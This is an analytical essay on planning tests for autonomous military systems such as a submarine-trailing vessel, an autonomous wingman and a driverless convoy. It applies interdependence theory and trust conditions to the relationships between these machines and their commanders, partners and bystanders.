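# Command, partnership and observer relationships between people and autonomous military systems, and what they mean for test planning

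## What testers must show about an autonomous military system

An autonomous military system is a machine, such as a ship, an aircraft or a truck, that chooses its own actions in situations nobody scripted. Before an armed service uses one, testers have to produce evidence that it works and that people can safely be near it. With ordinary equipment, testers could check the machine against its specification and leave much of the rest to the operator's training. An autonomous system has an operator at the controls only occasionally, or not at all. Its behaviour still affects people such as the commander who sends it out, the pilot who flies beside it and the captain of a merchant ship that crosses its path. They need different things from it, so evidence that satisfies the commander may be of no use to the captain.

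In *T&E of Autonomous Systems* ("T&E" is test and evaluation), Don Strausberger of the Georgia Tech Research Institute proposed that test planners work out early who these people are and how they relate to the machine. He presented the proposal in March 2017 at a test conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a US industry body.

### Automation and autonomy

Strausberger takes his definitions of automation and autonomy from the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), written by a group set up to coordinate research on testing autonomy. His institute was one of the group's outside collaborators. The group defines an automated system as one that runs with little or no human involvement but does only the specific things its designers built into it. An autonomous system can also respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before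 it was deployed. Strausberger calls these "rule-based" and "decision-based" responses. For example, an autopilot that holds a ship on a set heading is automated, while a vessel that meets a fishing fleet it wasn't told about and decides for itself whether to go around or wait is autonomous.

The line is blurrier than that makes it sound. A rule such as "give way to vessels on the starboard side" covers countless encounters that no programmer ever pictured. The working group acknowledged a "great debate" over both words and simply picked definitions that suited the systems it had to deal with. Five years later Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, still found no consensus. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, and they had an awkward example to hand. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence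 Center had asked acquisition programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI. None did, and the centre's own count was several hundred. (Budgets or politics may have had something to do with it, as Porter and colleagues allow.)

The broader definition of autonomy for testers includes any system that makes decisions from information about its environment, within the limits of a task. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a troublesome system. The narrower 2015 definition is more useful for working out what people need from the machine, because it focuses on unanticipated situations, where people used to rely on an operator.

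### What the operator used to do

The Department of Defense working group wrote in 2015 that certification often rested on the assumption that a human operator would make up for brittle software, meaning software that cannot cope with errors or new situations. The operator was expected to monitor the software, shut it down if necessary and recover from its failures. For example, a watch officer might notice a small boat that the radar had lost in the swell and alter course, so nobody had to prove that the radar would find every such boat. The group quotes a 2014 report in which the National Research Council made a similar point about civil aviation. Assessors could certify the aircraft and the crew separately when the crew supplied nearly all the intelligence, but they can no longer do so once the crew and the machine share it.

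Without the officer, the system has to make those adjustments itself. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this work as a loop borrowed from military theory: observe the surroundings, orient (make sense of the sensor data), decide, act, and repeat as things change. A fault at one step can grow at the next. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user towards the people who design, build and test the system.

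More testing alone is not enough because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of conditions that can vary. Twenty conditions with five settings each (sea state, visibility and traffic, for example) make about 95 trillion combinations. Some conditions also involve other people, who react to what the system does, and the system's earlier decisions can change its later ones. The working group concluded that testing every state and every input was not feasible for such systems.

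Trust becomes part of test planning at this point. According to the group, certification had until then removed the need for trust by testing a system in every situation it might meet in service. That overstates how thorough the testing was, as the group partly admits a few pages later when it calls the belief that current software is tested exhaustively a "misguided assumption". Quality checks and a competent person on the spot had made up for what was left untested.

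Software can take over part of that person's job. In what the group calls run-time assurance, a simple, certified monitor compares the system's behaviour with fixed limits and hands control to a simpler, proven controller when the system breaks one. The monitor is small enough for testers to check thoroughly. But it only enforces limits that somebody thought to write down, and a good operator drew on more than those. Strausberger lists values, empathy, compassion and a sense of cost and risk among the things that guide human decisions but that the autonomy of 2017 did not account for. He expected their absence to change what people would accept from a machine, and so what testers would have to show.

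### In, on and out of the loop

The operator's role can be reduced by degrees, usually described as three levels. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees or intervenes.

One autonomous truck can illustrate all three levels. On a clear road it drives with nobody watching, and the human is out of the loop. In a busier district a controller follows its progress on a screen, ready to stop it, and is on the loop. If a road crew has closed a lane, the truck pulls over, proposes a way round and waits for the controller's approval, so the controller is in the loop. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar vehicle, which signals a control room when it detects road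 works so that a remote operator can guide it through. A single system may move between all three levels during one trip, so testers also have to examine the changeovers, including the case in which the system relies on a human to intervene and no human does.

Having a person on the loop does not guarantee adequate oversight. In missile defence, the guidebook's example, the time between warning and impact may be too short for the operator to respond effectively. The operator may also trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. Porter and colleagues point out that even a fully autonomous system, where people are "out of the loop", has a human somewhere in its chain of decisions, if only to give the initial orders.

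The loop levels describe who may approve or interrupt the system's actions. They leave out the merchant captain, who has no control over the vessel approaching him but has a great deal at stake in what it does next. A planner can therefore settle the loop level for every phase of a mission and still not know whom the test evidence has to convince.

### Two stages of testing

US military testing has two main stages. Developmental test takes place while engineers are still building the system. *Development Test and Evaluation*, an AcqNotes page on US defence acquisition, defines it as comparing a system or its components with requirements and specifications, which reduces risk and shows developers their progress. Testers can use simulations and prototypes as well as finished hardware. For example, they might run a collision-avoidance program through ten thousand simulated crossings before anyone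 launches the vessel.

Operational test judges whether the system is fit for service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires testers to evaluate a system that represents what the forces will receive, with trained operators, in realistic conditions that include likely weather and threats. Testers take some of their scenarios from the concept of operations, the document that describes how, where and with whom a system will be used. Tests of an autonomous system depend heavily on this document. For example, an autonomous vessel meets very few strangers on an empty stretch of ocean but hundreds in a strait, so if the concept of operations leaves out where it will sail, the testers cannot know which people to include. The 2015 working group named unclear concepts of operations among the gaps in its field, and the 2025 guidebook still lists them as a difficulty.

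For autonomous systems, the balance between the stages of testing is shifting. The Department of Defense group argued in 2015 that most of the testing would have to happen before the complete system reached a range, so that the final tests would confirm existing evidence. Operational testers must also now examine more than before. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires them to assess how human and machine work together, including how usable the system is, how quickly it responds and how often it does something unintended. As issued in December 2024, the manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI because test procedures for them had not matured.

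Both stages naturally include the people who operate the system or fight alongside it, but bystanders without operator training, such as a motorist who ends up behind a robotic convoy, are included only if someone thinks to add them to the test.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Testers must distinguish between trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. Trust is a person's belief that the system will act to limit the risk that person runs. Trustworthiness is the system's measurable fitness to be relied on. In the Department of Defense guidebook, it begins with effective performance, followed by safety, security, reliability and similar qualities. People must also be able to understand the system, it should report problems it cannot handle, and humans must be able to take control when these things fail.

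Reliance is the behaviour that trust can lead to. A pilot who believes that the aircraft flying beside her will keep its distance, and so stops checking, is relying on it. She could also stop checking because she is too busy to look, even if she doesn't trust it much. Testers who record only what people did can therefore misjudge how much those people trusted the system.

People's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. They may rely on a poor system or switch off a good one, and better hardware will not necessarily fix either problem. Training, experience and personality also affect trust, and the guidebook leaves military leaders to manage these. A tester can therefore establish that a vessel avoids collisions in a given range of conditions without knowing whether the captains who encounter it will trust it to do so.

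### Three questions for a test professional

Strausberger used three cases, each from a research programme of the time, to ask his audience how a test professional can generate enough evidence to assure the people concerned.

The first case is a fleet of 40 fully autonomous surface vessels on 90-day submarine hunts. Their commander needs to know that they will not damage their own fleet or cause an international incident by colliding with something. The case is modeled on a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency project for a vessel that could stay at sea for months with sparse remote supervision.

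Strausberger sets no acceptable collision rate, but his figures can be used to estimate how much testing would be needed. Forty vessels at sea for 90 days make 3,600 vessel-days. Suppose the commander wants a 95 per cent chance that a deployment passes without a collision. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate $r$ per vessel-day, that chance is $e^{-3600r}$, so $r$ can be no higher than about 1.4 in 100,000. To demonstrate such a rate through sea trials alone, at 95 per cent confidence and with no collisions during the trials, testers need about $3/r$ vessel-days, or roughly 210,000. The whole fleet would have to sail for more than 14 years without a software update. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulation and from tests of parts.

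The second case is an autonomous "wingman" that flies with a crewed fighter. It must follow the rules for avoiding mid-air collisions and take evasive action when necessary, and the lead pilot must trust it enough for the two of them to complete the mission. The pilot has a far more personal stake than the fleet commander, because a mistake by the wingman could kill her. If she doesn't trust it, she will spend the sortie watching it.

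The third case is a military convoy in which driverless trucks follow a leader. Here testers must satisfy the people who encounter the convoy. These people should find its behaviour "appropriate" in all instances, so that they can go about their business as if every truck had a driver. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to take part, and their safety is at risk on an ordinary road.

The three cases also need different evidence. An analyst could settle the first by counting collisions, without asking anyone's opinion. The third depends on opinions, since onlookers judge what is "appropriate". No finite test could show that the system meets that standard "in all instances". The wingman case needs both kinds of evidence. A planner who asked only whether the system is safe in all three cases would probably do a decent job on the first and miss most of the third.

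Strausberger proposed sorting people by how much they and the system depend on each other. His twenty slides contain no experiments or data, and he said they were meant to drive discussion in the test community. Two of the last slides are mostly open questions: how to measure trust, what would count as a pass, and whether the work belongs to developmental test, operational test, training or all of them. Planners should therefore treat his claim that this sorting "will aid" test planning as a proposal.

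*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Office of the Undersecretary of Defense established a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023, six years after Strausberger asked how to measure trust. The paper comes from a US Army research centre that took part in the effort.

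## Who depends on whom: the two measures behind the relationships

Strausberger sorts people on a diagram with two axes. He defines the first, which runs from independent to dependent, as how much the human relies on the autonomy. The second compares how much the person and the system need each other, from the person needing the system at one end to the system needing the person at the other. He calls the middle, where the needs balance, symmetric. He places three relationships on the diagram. In command, a person sets the mission and the system carries it out largely unsupervised. In partnership, a person and a system carry out one task together and each needs the other. An observer, such as another ship's captain, meets the system without directing it or working with it.

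The axes have no numbers, so the positions given here are inferred from his definitions and examples. Partnership belongs at the dependent end of one axis and in the symmetric middle of the other, since he calls the crewed fighter and its wingman "closely coupled". The observer belongs at the independent end because it has no part in the mission. Command belongs on the side where the person needs the system, because the commander can't follow a submarine for three months himself and the vessel can do it with little help from him. Someone could argue for the opposite side, because the vessel has no mission until the commander gives it one.

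His wording isn't quite consistent either. A summary slide lists "Peer", "Partnership" and "Command", and omits the observer. "Peer" may be another name for the observer, but it is an odd word for a merchant captain who has never heard of the vessel. His definition of the first axis also refers to relying, which is something people do, while the axis labels refer to dependence. That difference matters for bystanders. A pedestrian who hasn't noticed a driverless truck isn't relying on it, but her safety depends on its brakes. Dependence, meaning how much one side's actions affect the other side's outcome, is the more useful measure here, and social psychologists worked out how to calculate it decades ago.

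### Calculating dependence

The calculation comes from interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed to study how people affect one another. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Wagner and Arkin applied the theory to robots in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction* (2008). The briefing's axes closely resemble two of the theory's four dimensions, and Wagner later worked at the same research institute as Strausberger. But the slides don't cite the theory, so the resemblance doesn't prove where the axes came from.

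Kelley and Thibaut use a table of outcomes to describe a situation. Each side chooses an action, and each combination of actions gives each side a result, good or bad. Game theorists use the same kind of table, but they usually assume that players know all the payoffs and maximise their own. Interdependence theory makes neither assumption, and an outcome can include things like concern for the other person.

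With two actions on each side, the person has four possible outcomes:

| | System takes action X | System takes action Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes action 1** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Person takes action 2** | $c$ | $d$ |

Three numbers describe what drives these outcomes. The person's own control is how much she changes her result by switching actions, averaged over what the system might do:

$$B = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{c+d}{2}$$

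Partner control is how much the system changes her result by switching its action, averaged over what she might do:

$$P = \frac{a+c}{2} - \frac{b+d}{2}$$

Joint control is how much her result turns on the combination, that is, on whether the two actions fit together:

$$J = \frac{a+d}{2} - \frac{b+c}{2}$$

Her dependence is the share of the variation that she doesn't control alone:

$$D = \frac{P^2 + J^2}{B^2 + P^2 + J^2}$$

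Her dependence score is 0 when only her own choice affects her result and 1 when her choice, taken by itself, makes no difference on average. The signs of $B$, $P$ and $J$ only show which action is better, and squaring removes them. The system has its own table of outcomes and dependence score, with the rows and columns swapped.

Wagner and Arkin illustrate this with a chemical spill. A person operates one robot by remote control to rescue victims, while an autonomous robot cleans up. Either robot could do either job, and there are two victims and five hazards. With some chemicals, the jobs don't interfere. The autonomous robot then scores 5 for cleaning and 1 for rescuing, whatever the person does, so $B$ is 4 (ignoring the sign), $P$ and $J$ are 0, and its dependence is 0. With other chemicals, someone has to clean the victims before anyone can move them. The person and the autonomous robot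 then score only when they pick the same job, with 2 each for rescuing and 5 each for cleaning. $B$ and $P$ are 1.5 and $J$ is 3.5, which gives each side a dependence of about 0.87. Only the chemical has changed, so a relationship in this sense depends on the situation, and a planner can't determine it from the machine's specification.

Symmetry is harder to pin down. Strausberger defines it as a ratio between the human's reliance on the system and the system's reliance on the human, but a ratio breaks down when the system doesn't depend on the person at all, because the planner would be dividing by zero. Wagner and Arkin devised a formula that avoids this. With $h$ for the human and $s$ for the system, it is

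$$\delta = \frac{(B_s^2 + P_h^2 + J_s^2) - (B_h^2 + P_s^2 + J_h^2)}{B_s^2 + P_s^2 + J_s^2 + B_h^2 + P_h^2 + J_h^2}$$

A $\delta$ of +1 should mean that the human depends on the system and the system doesn't depend on the human, −1 the reverse, and 0 a balance. The paper's own spill example shows a flaw in the formula. When the jobs don't interfere, neither the human nor the robot depends on the other. But $B_s$ is 4, $B_h$ is 0.5 and everything else is 0, so $\delta$ is 15.75/16.25, or about 0.97, which should mean that the human depends almost entirely on the robot. The formula compares raw amounts, so the robot's larger stake in its own choice counts as power over the human.

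Subtracting one dependence score from the other, $D_h - D_s$, avoids the problem. The difference is 0 for both versions of the spill and close to 1 when only the person depends on the other side. Gulati and Sytch (2007) describe a precedent from 1962, when Emerson distinguished the sum of two actors' dependence on each other, which he called "cohesion", from the difference between them, which he called "power advantage". The two can change separately, so a pair may come to depend on each other more without either gaining a power advantage.

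The two dimensions the briefing leaves out are basis of control, which separates trading favours from acting together, and correspondence, which records whether the same outcomes are good for both sides. Without correspondence, the diagram would place an enemy submarine and the vessel hunting it next to the pilot and her wingman, because the submarine and the vessel each depend heavily, and about equally, on what the other does. This does no harm as long as planners use the diagram only for people whom the system is meant to help or leave alone, as Strausberger does.

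Some evidence suggests that people notice these dimensions themselves. *How do people think about interdependence?* reports that people can reliably tell situations apart by mutual dependence and power, which are close to the briefing's axes, and by conflict, which the briefing doesn't cover.

### Same supervision, different relationship

The wingman, like the submarine hunter, works with little supervision. The Air Force wanted it to fly "without full-time direction from the manned aircraft". On the usual scale of human in, on or out of the loop, the two machines would get much the same label. Two invented examples show how much their relationships with people can still differ.

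A pilot and her wingman approach a target that a radar-guided missile battery defends. She can attack or turn back, and the wingman can jam the radar or hold back. Outcomes run from 0 to 10:

| | Wingman jams the radar | Wingman holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot attacks** | pilot 10, wingman 10 | pilot 0, wingman 2 |
| **Pilot turns back** | pilot 4, wingman 0 | pilot 4, wingman 4 |

If the pilot attacks without the wingman's jamming, the battery will probably shoot her down. If she turns back, she is safe but the mission fails. The wingman is scored on its assigned job, which is to support a successful attack and survive, so its score is lowest when it exposes itself by jamming and the pilot does not attack. For the pilot, $B$ is 1, $P$ is 5 and $J$ is 5, so her dependence is 50/51, or 0.98. For the wingman, $B$ is 2, $P$ is 4 and $J$ is 6, so its dependence is 52/56, or 0.93.

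In the other example a vessel has found a submarine. It can keep following or break off. Its commander, far away, can leave it alone or send new instructions, which interrupt its work a little:

| | Vessel keeps following | Vessel breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| **Commander leaves it alone** | commander 10, vessel 10 | commander 2, vessel 2 |
| **Commander sends instructions** | commander 8, vessel 8 | commander 2, vessel 0 |

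The commander's $B$ is 1, his $P$ is 7 and his $J$ is 1, so his dependence is also 50/51. The vessel's $B$ is 8, its $P$ is 2 and its $J$ is 0, so its dependence is only 4/68.

| Pair | Human's dependence | System's dependence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and wingman | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Commander and vessel | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The payoffs are deliberately set so that the two humans depend equally on their machines. The cases differ in whether the machine also depends on the human. This supports placing command on the "person needs system" side, at least for a vessel that is already under way. It also affects how to run a trial, because testing the wingman without a pilot leaves out much of what determines its performance, whereas the vessel can follow a submarine for days without the commander doing anything.

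Dependence is a share, so it shows where the variation in someone's outcome comes from but not how much is at stake. If all the pilot's outcomes were multiplied by a hundred, her score would still be 0.98. The commander has the same score, even though the pilot may die and the commander may lose track of a submarine. A planner who uses the scores would have to record the stakes alongside them.

Wagner and Arkin concede that nobody has a general method for assigning the payoffs in such tables, but they point out that the order of the outcomes often matters more than the exact values. In the pilot's case, raising the value of turning back from 4 to 6 doesn't change her score.

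Leaving out an option may be a more serious mistake than listing an invalid one. In experiments for his doctoral thesis, Wagner (2009) had a robot choose actions from tables containing deliberate errors. When 90 per cent of the listed actions were invalid, the robot still chose wrongly only 22 per cent of the time, but missing actions did more damage. Wagner was studying how robots choose, which is a different use of the tables. Still, it seems wise for planners to list too many options rather than too few, and to ask pilots and ship's officers what is missing.

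### When a situation demands trust

People can depend on a machine without having to trust it. In *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) set out to separate the two. They treat trust as a belief about risk and derive from this four conditions that a situation must meet before it calls for trust.

His example is the trust fall, a team-building game in which one person leans back and another is supposed to catch her. Being caught is worth 6 to her, hitting the floor −6, and staying upright 0.

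1. The person who trusts must act before she knows what the other will do. The faller can't wait to see whether the catcher raises his arms.
2. If she takes the trusting action, her outcome must depend on the other side by more than some threshold. For the faller the gap between 6 and −6 is 12.
3. If she takes the untrusting action, her outcome must hardly depend on the other side. Standing upright is worth 0 whatever the catcher does.
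4. Trust that the other side honours must be better for her than not trusting, and not trusting must be better than trust that the other side breaks. For the faller, 6 beats 0 and 0 beats −6.

The fifth condition is that she believes the other person is likely enough to catch her. The other four describe the situation, whoever the catcher is. Wagner and Robinette (2016), in *Towards Robots that Trust*, explain why it is useful to separate her belief from the situation. A trust fall over broken glass is far riskier than one over grass, regardless of the catcher's reputation. Military testers therefore need more than a record of a wingman's past reliability to work out how much risk a mission poses to the pilot.

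The pilot in the earlier table meets the last three situational conditions. Attacking brings her 10 or 0 depending on the wingman, turning back brings 4 either way, and 4 lies between the two. The condition about timing depends on how the mission runs. If she has to commit before the wingman starts jamming, the situation requires trust. If she can wait until she sees the enemy radar go quiet, that decision doesn't require trust, because she can check before she risks anything, even though she still depends on the wingman. Moving a single action by half a minute could therefore determine whether a test of this attack can measure trust.

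Wagner also ran the test on five standard situations from a catalogue by Kelley and others. In the one he calls cooperative, a person depends on her partner but doesn't need to trust them. She gets 13 if they both cooperate and 6 in every other case. By the formula above, her dependence is 0.67, but she has nothing to lose by cooperating, because if her partner doesn't, she still gets the 6 she would have got by not cooperating. The situation therefore fails the fourth condition for trust.

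He set both thresholds at 6 for these cases and says the choice was arbitrary. A military test would need a better reason, because the thresholds determine how large a loss counts as a risk and how small a loss somebody can ignore. People may well judge the same loss differently, as a fleet commander and a fishing skipper might with a scraped hull.

To test whether the conditions match what ordinary people mean by trust, Wagner and Robinette asked people to judge whether written stories, and in a second experiment mazes, required trust. These judgements correlated with the conditions' predictions at 0.592 for the stories and 0.406 for the mazes. Wagner and Robinette call this strong for a study of human subjects, but squaring the figures shows that the predictions account for about 35 per cent of the variation for the stories and 16 per cent for the mazes. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust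 Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) likewise report that their experiments partly support the framework and partly conflict with it. The conditions are good enough for listing the moments in a mission when trust is probably at issue, but testers should still ask the pilots.

### Forced trust

The third condition assumes that a safe option exists, but often there isn't one. Wagner found this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in which two people each do better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. In his version, a person who cooperates gets 8 or 0 depending on the partner, and one who betrays gets 12 or 4. Either choice leaves the person exposed to what the partner does, so by this test the situation doesn't demand trust. He suggests that it may involve another kind, forced trust, in which every available action leaves a person at risk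 from the other side's behaviour.

(He also calls the prisoner's dilemma a borderline case that would demand ordinary trust if the 8 became a 9 and the thresholds moved to 8 and 9. This looks like a slip. Betraying a cooperative partner would still bring 12, which is more than 9, so the fourth condition would still fail. The idea of forced trust doesn't depend on it.)

Forced trust can easily arise at sea. Suppose a merchant captain meets an autonomous vessel at close quarters in a narrow channel, and each can hold course or turn. If he holds and the vessel turns, he passes safely and scores 10. If he turns and the vessel holds, he also passes safely but loses some time and scores 8. If both hold, they collide, and if both turn, they turn into the same water and collide as well. His safety depends on the vessel whichever he chooses. On a literal reading of the four conditions, no trust is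 involved, although he has at least as much reason to worry as the pilot, who had the option of going home.

Forced trust makes it even harder to infer trust from behaviour. The captain would have had to rely on the vessel whatever he did, and he may have held his course while expecting the worst, so a tester who saw him hold it would have little evidence that he trusted the vessel. To find out, testers would have to ask him directly or give him a safe alternative and see whether he takes it.

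Testers can also look for the distance at which trust becomes forced. Five miles away in open water, the captain can make a wide turn that keeps him clear of the vessel whatever it does, but he can't do that at a few hundred metres in a loaded ship that takes a long time to turn. The distance at which he loses his last safe option depends on his ship, the speeds and the room available, and a simulation can estimate it. If the vessel signals what it will do before they are that close, the captain still has a choice.

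### What a machine can need

One might think that half of Strausberger's second axis, "system needs person", is empty, because a machine such as a truck wants nothing and so has no stake in the relationship. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) raise a similar complaint about research on trust in robots in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* They argue that trust between people involves commitments on both sides and the possibility of betrayal. A robot can disappoint its user by breaking down or by being less capable than she thought, but they argue that it cannot betray her, because betrayal takes self-interest and an intention to harm. They conclude that what roboticists call trust may be something else, perhaps just reliance on a tool.

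Zonca and Sciutti (2021), in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, make the opposing case. In an experiment they describe, people and a humanoid robot made judgements about what they saw and signalled how much they trusted each other's answers. The robot's answers were always extremely accurate, but the experimenters varied how much trust it showed. People failed to learn from a robot that showed a lot of trust in them, apparently because they took this as a sign of incompetence. But they were unwilling to show it their distrust if they expected to work with it again. People evidently respond to a machine's signs of trust, whatever produces them. Zonca and Sciutti also discuss a proposal to give robots a goal of self-preservation, so that they would have something to lose.

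A test planner can use the dependence score without settling any of this, because the score only needs a measurable outcome. For a military system, the obvious one is how well it does its assigned job. "The truck needs its controller" then means that the truck does worse without her. Testers can check this by running the same route with the controller at her desk and then without her. The two runs should look the same on a clear road, but at a closed lane, a truck that waits for her approval will stay stopped in the second run until somebody arrives.

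There is a catch, because the truck's job is really the army's job. If planners score both the person and the machine by the success of the mission, both have the same table of outcomes. The person's partner control is then the system's own control, and vice versa, and their dependence scores add up to

$$D_h + D_s = 1 + \frac{J^2}{B^2 + P^2 + J^2}$$

Both scores can come close to 1 only if joint control outweighs everything else. A partnership with a shared goal is therefore symmetric and highly dependent only when success comes from how the two sides' actions fit together. When one side's performance almost entirely determines the result, as in the vessel's pursuit, the relationship is lopsided even though the goal is shared. Planners can quickly check a claim of "teaming", a word that system descriptions use freely, by asking whether the machine's best action changes with what the human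 does. If it never does, there isn't much joint control, and the relationship is probably closer to command than to partnership.

### Dependent for what?

The diagram places the merchant captain at the independent end. This is right for the mission, where his dependence is 0 because it makes no difference to him whether the vessel finds its submarine. For avoiding a collision in the narrow channel, the payoffs above give him a $B$ of 1, a $P$ of 1 and a $J$ of 9, which makes his dependence 82/83, or 0.99. If the vessel's payoffs mirror his, the two are highly and equally dependent on each other, which gives them the same position on the diagram as the pilot and the wingman.

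Strausberger seems to have had both senses in mind. He places observers outside the mission, but asks that the vessel's behaviour "instill trust" in other captains and that the convoy pose no unacceptable risk to the traffic and pedestrians around it. These requirements make sense only if the machine can affect what happens to those people. The easiest fix is to state which outcome each position refers to, so that an observer is marked as independent for the mission and dependent for safety. One person can then have two positions on the diagram without contradiction.

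After the repair, the two axes alone no longer separate observers from partners. Partners also share a task and can agree beforehand on how to do it. The pilot knows what the wingman is for and has presumably practised with it. The captain has to coordinate just as closely, for a few minutes, with a vessel he knows nothing about, relying only on the rules of the sea and what he can see the vessel do. In that respect, the observer's position may be the hardest to test, although it looked the least demanding on the diagram.

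### Dependence and authority

A symmetric partnership does not give the wingman as much say as the pilot. Each can badly affect the other's outcome, but only the pilot can call off the attack. Readers could easily confuse influence over outcomes with the right to give orders, partly because interdependence theory also deals with power. *Interdependence*, a University of Connecticut page on social power, describes the original 1959 version as a formal theory of power, in the sense of influence. *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* (Razin and Feigh, 2019) likewise includes power among the concepts that its extension of the theory to automation helps to explain.

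In command, the party with authority is the more dependent one. The commander in the earlier example depends on the vessel far more than it depends on him, so the vessel has the power advantage by Emerson's definition. Yet the commander holds all the authority and can recall the vessel, reassign it or have it scrapped. The same thing happens in human organisations, where a general may depend completely on the one engineer who can repair a bridge but still has authority over that engineer.

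A tester would check authority and dependence separately. To test authority, she orders the wingman to break off in the middle of an attack and measures whether it obeys and how quickly. To test dependence, she makes the jamming fail without warning in a simulator and sees what happens to the pilot. A wingman could pass either test and fail the other. It might obey every order instantly but jam too unreliably for any pilot to attack with it, or it might jam well but ignore the order to break off.

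A commander may also have less authority in practice than he has formally. Suppose he can legally recall the vessel at any moment but has radio contact with it only once every six hours. Between contacts, he depends on the vessel's decisions as much as if he had no right to give orders. The dependence score, unlike the loop level, measures whose outcome suffers if nobody intervenes. In this case a planner also needs the communications schedule, because it determines how long the commander must wait to correct a bad decision.

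## Command: a commander and a submarine-hunting vessel

Strausberger's first example is a vessel he calls the Sub Hunter. Its commander must trust that it "understands the mission intent and is effectively executing". The vessel can fail at either of these without failing at the other. It can execute its orders flawlessly but get the intent wrong, for instance by chasing a submarine into a neutral country's waters when the commander wanted above all to avoid a quarrel with that country. It can also get the intent right and fail because a fuel filter clogs.

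Testers can say that a vessel understands its commander's intent if, in situations the order doesn't cover, it does something the commander would have accepted, whether or not it really understands anything. This standard is demanding in a command relationship because the vessel will usually have to meet it with nobody watching.

### Sea Hunter

The Sub Hunter looks for submarines from the surface. The example comes from the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology. DARPA's *ACTUV* lists three goals. The first was to design the vessel on the assumption that no human would ever step aboard, which let the designers leave out crew quarters and passageways and build a cheap ship that could outrun a diesel-electric submarine. The second was for the vessel to travel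 thousands of kilometres over several months while following the rules of navigation, managing its own machinery and coping with an intelligent adversary. The third was to use unconventional sensors to track the quietest submarines continuously.

The vessel was to do all this under "sparse remote supervisory control", meaning that a person far away assigns the task and checks on the vessel occasionally but doesn't steer. DARPA doesn't quantify "sparse". The plan allowed for people to pilot the vessel remotely if a mission required it, and envisaged a price of $20 million per vessel.

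The prototype, Sea Hunter, is a 132-foot trimaran that reached 27 knots in the speed tests described in DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Media Kit*. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA’s Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vessel Undergoes Testing* (2016), the first test of its autonomy had it follow a route of several waypoints with no person directing its course or speed. Following waypoints is closer to automation than to autonomy, so this test gave little evidence about intent. Sea Hunter's builder, Leidos, also tried out a control station from which a supervisor on land or at sea could assign new missions. Ball reported in February 2018, in *DARPA Completes Unmanned Surface Vessel Prototype*, that DARPA had finished the programme and handed Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research for further development.

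By late 2026 the Pentagon was reorganising how it buys, tests and commands uncrewed systems of every kind. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. As Vincent reports it, the memo doesn't single out the Navy's surface vessels, so it doesn't settle who will command Sea Hunter's successors.

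The plan also affects who will test the vessels. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a Pentagon office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. If it passes, one organisation could be responsible both for putting the vessels into service and for judging whether they are fit for use.

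### What the vessel needs from its commander

Once the vessel is following a submarine, it hardly depends on its commander from minute to minute. It depends on him mainly when it receives the mission, when it reaches a limit and when something happens that the order didn't cover. At those moments it needs his intent, the limits on what it may do and authorisation for particular steps.

Intent includes the purpose behind an order. DARPA wanted to trail submarines persistently to limit their capacity for surprise. A vessel can serve that purpose by staying close and letting the submarine's crew know it is there. If the commander wants to find out where the submarine patrols, the vessel should probably hang back. The order "Follow that submarine" covers both missions, so a vessel given only that order could follow at the wrong distance.

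Somebody also has to turn the commander's intent into a form that software can use. Sea Hunter's path planner, developed by the Carnegie Mellon robotics centre NREC, takes mission objectives and nautical charts as inputs. More generally, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes machines that weigh the commander's intent against current conditions, nearby ships or people, and their own state when selecting an action. This requires giving each factor a weight, and the commander may never see those weights.

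Suppose a submarine passes a badly charted shoal. If the vessel cuts across the shoal, it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping contact and a 2 per cent chance of running aground. If it goes round, it can't run aground, but its chance of keeping contact drops to 60 per cent. The planner counts a lost contact as a cost of 1 and a grounding as a cost of $w$. The expected costs are then

$$\text{across: } 0.1 + 0.02w \qquad\qquad \text{round: } 0.4$$

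The vessel cuts across whenever $w$ is below 15. An engineer, not the commander, chose the value of $w$, perhaps years before the order to "keep contact without undue risk." The vessel could pass every test of its sonar and steering without anyone finding out whether that value suits this commander on this mission.

The vessel's limits can go out of date while it is out of radio contact. If a coastal state closes an area to shipping an hour after the last contact, the vessel could enter that area while following its instructions and cause an international incident. A limit can also conflict with the task, as when the submarine crosses a boundary that the vessel must not cross. The order must state which takes priority, or the software's default behavior will determine what the vessel does.

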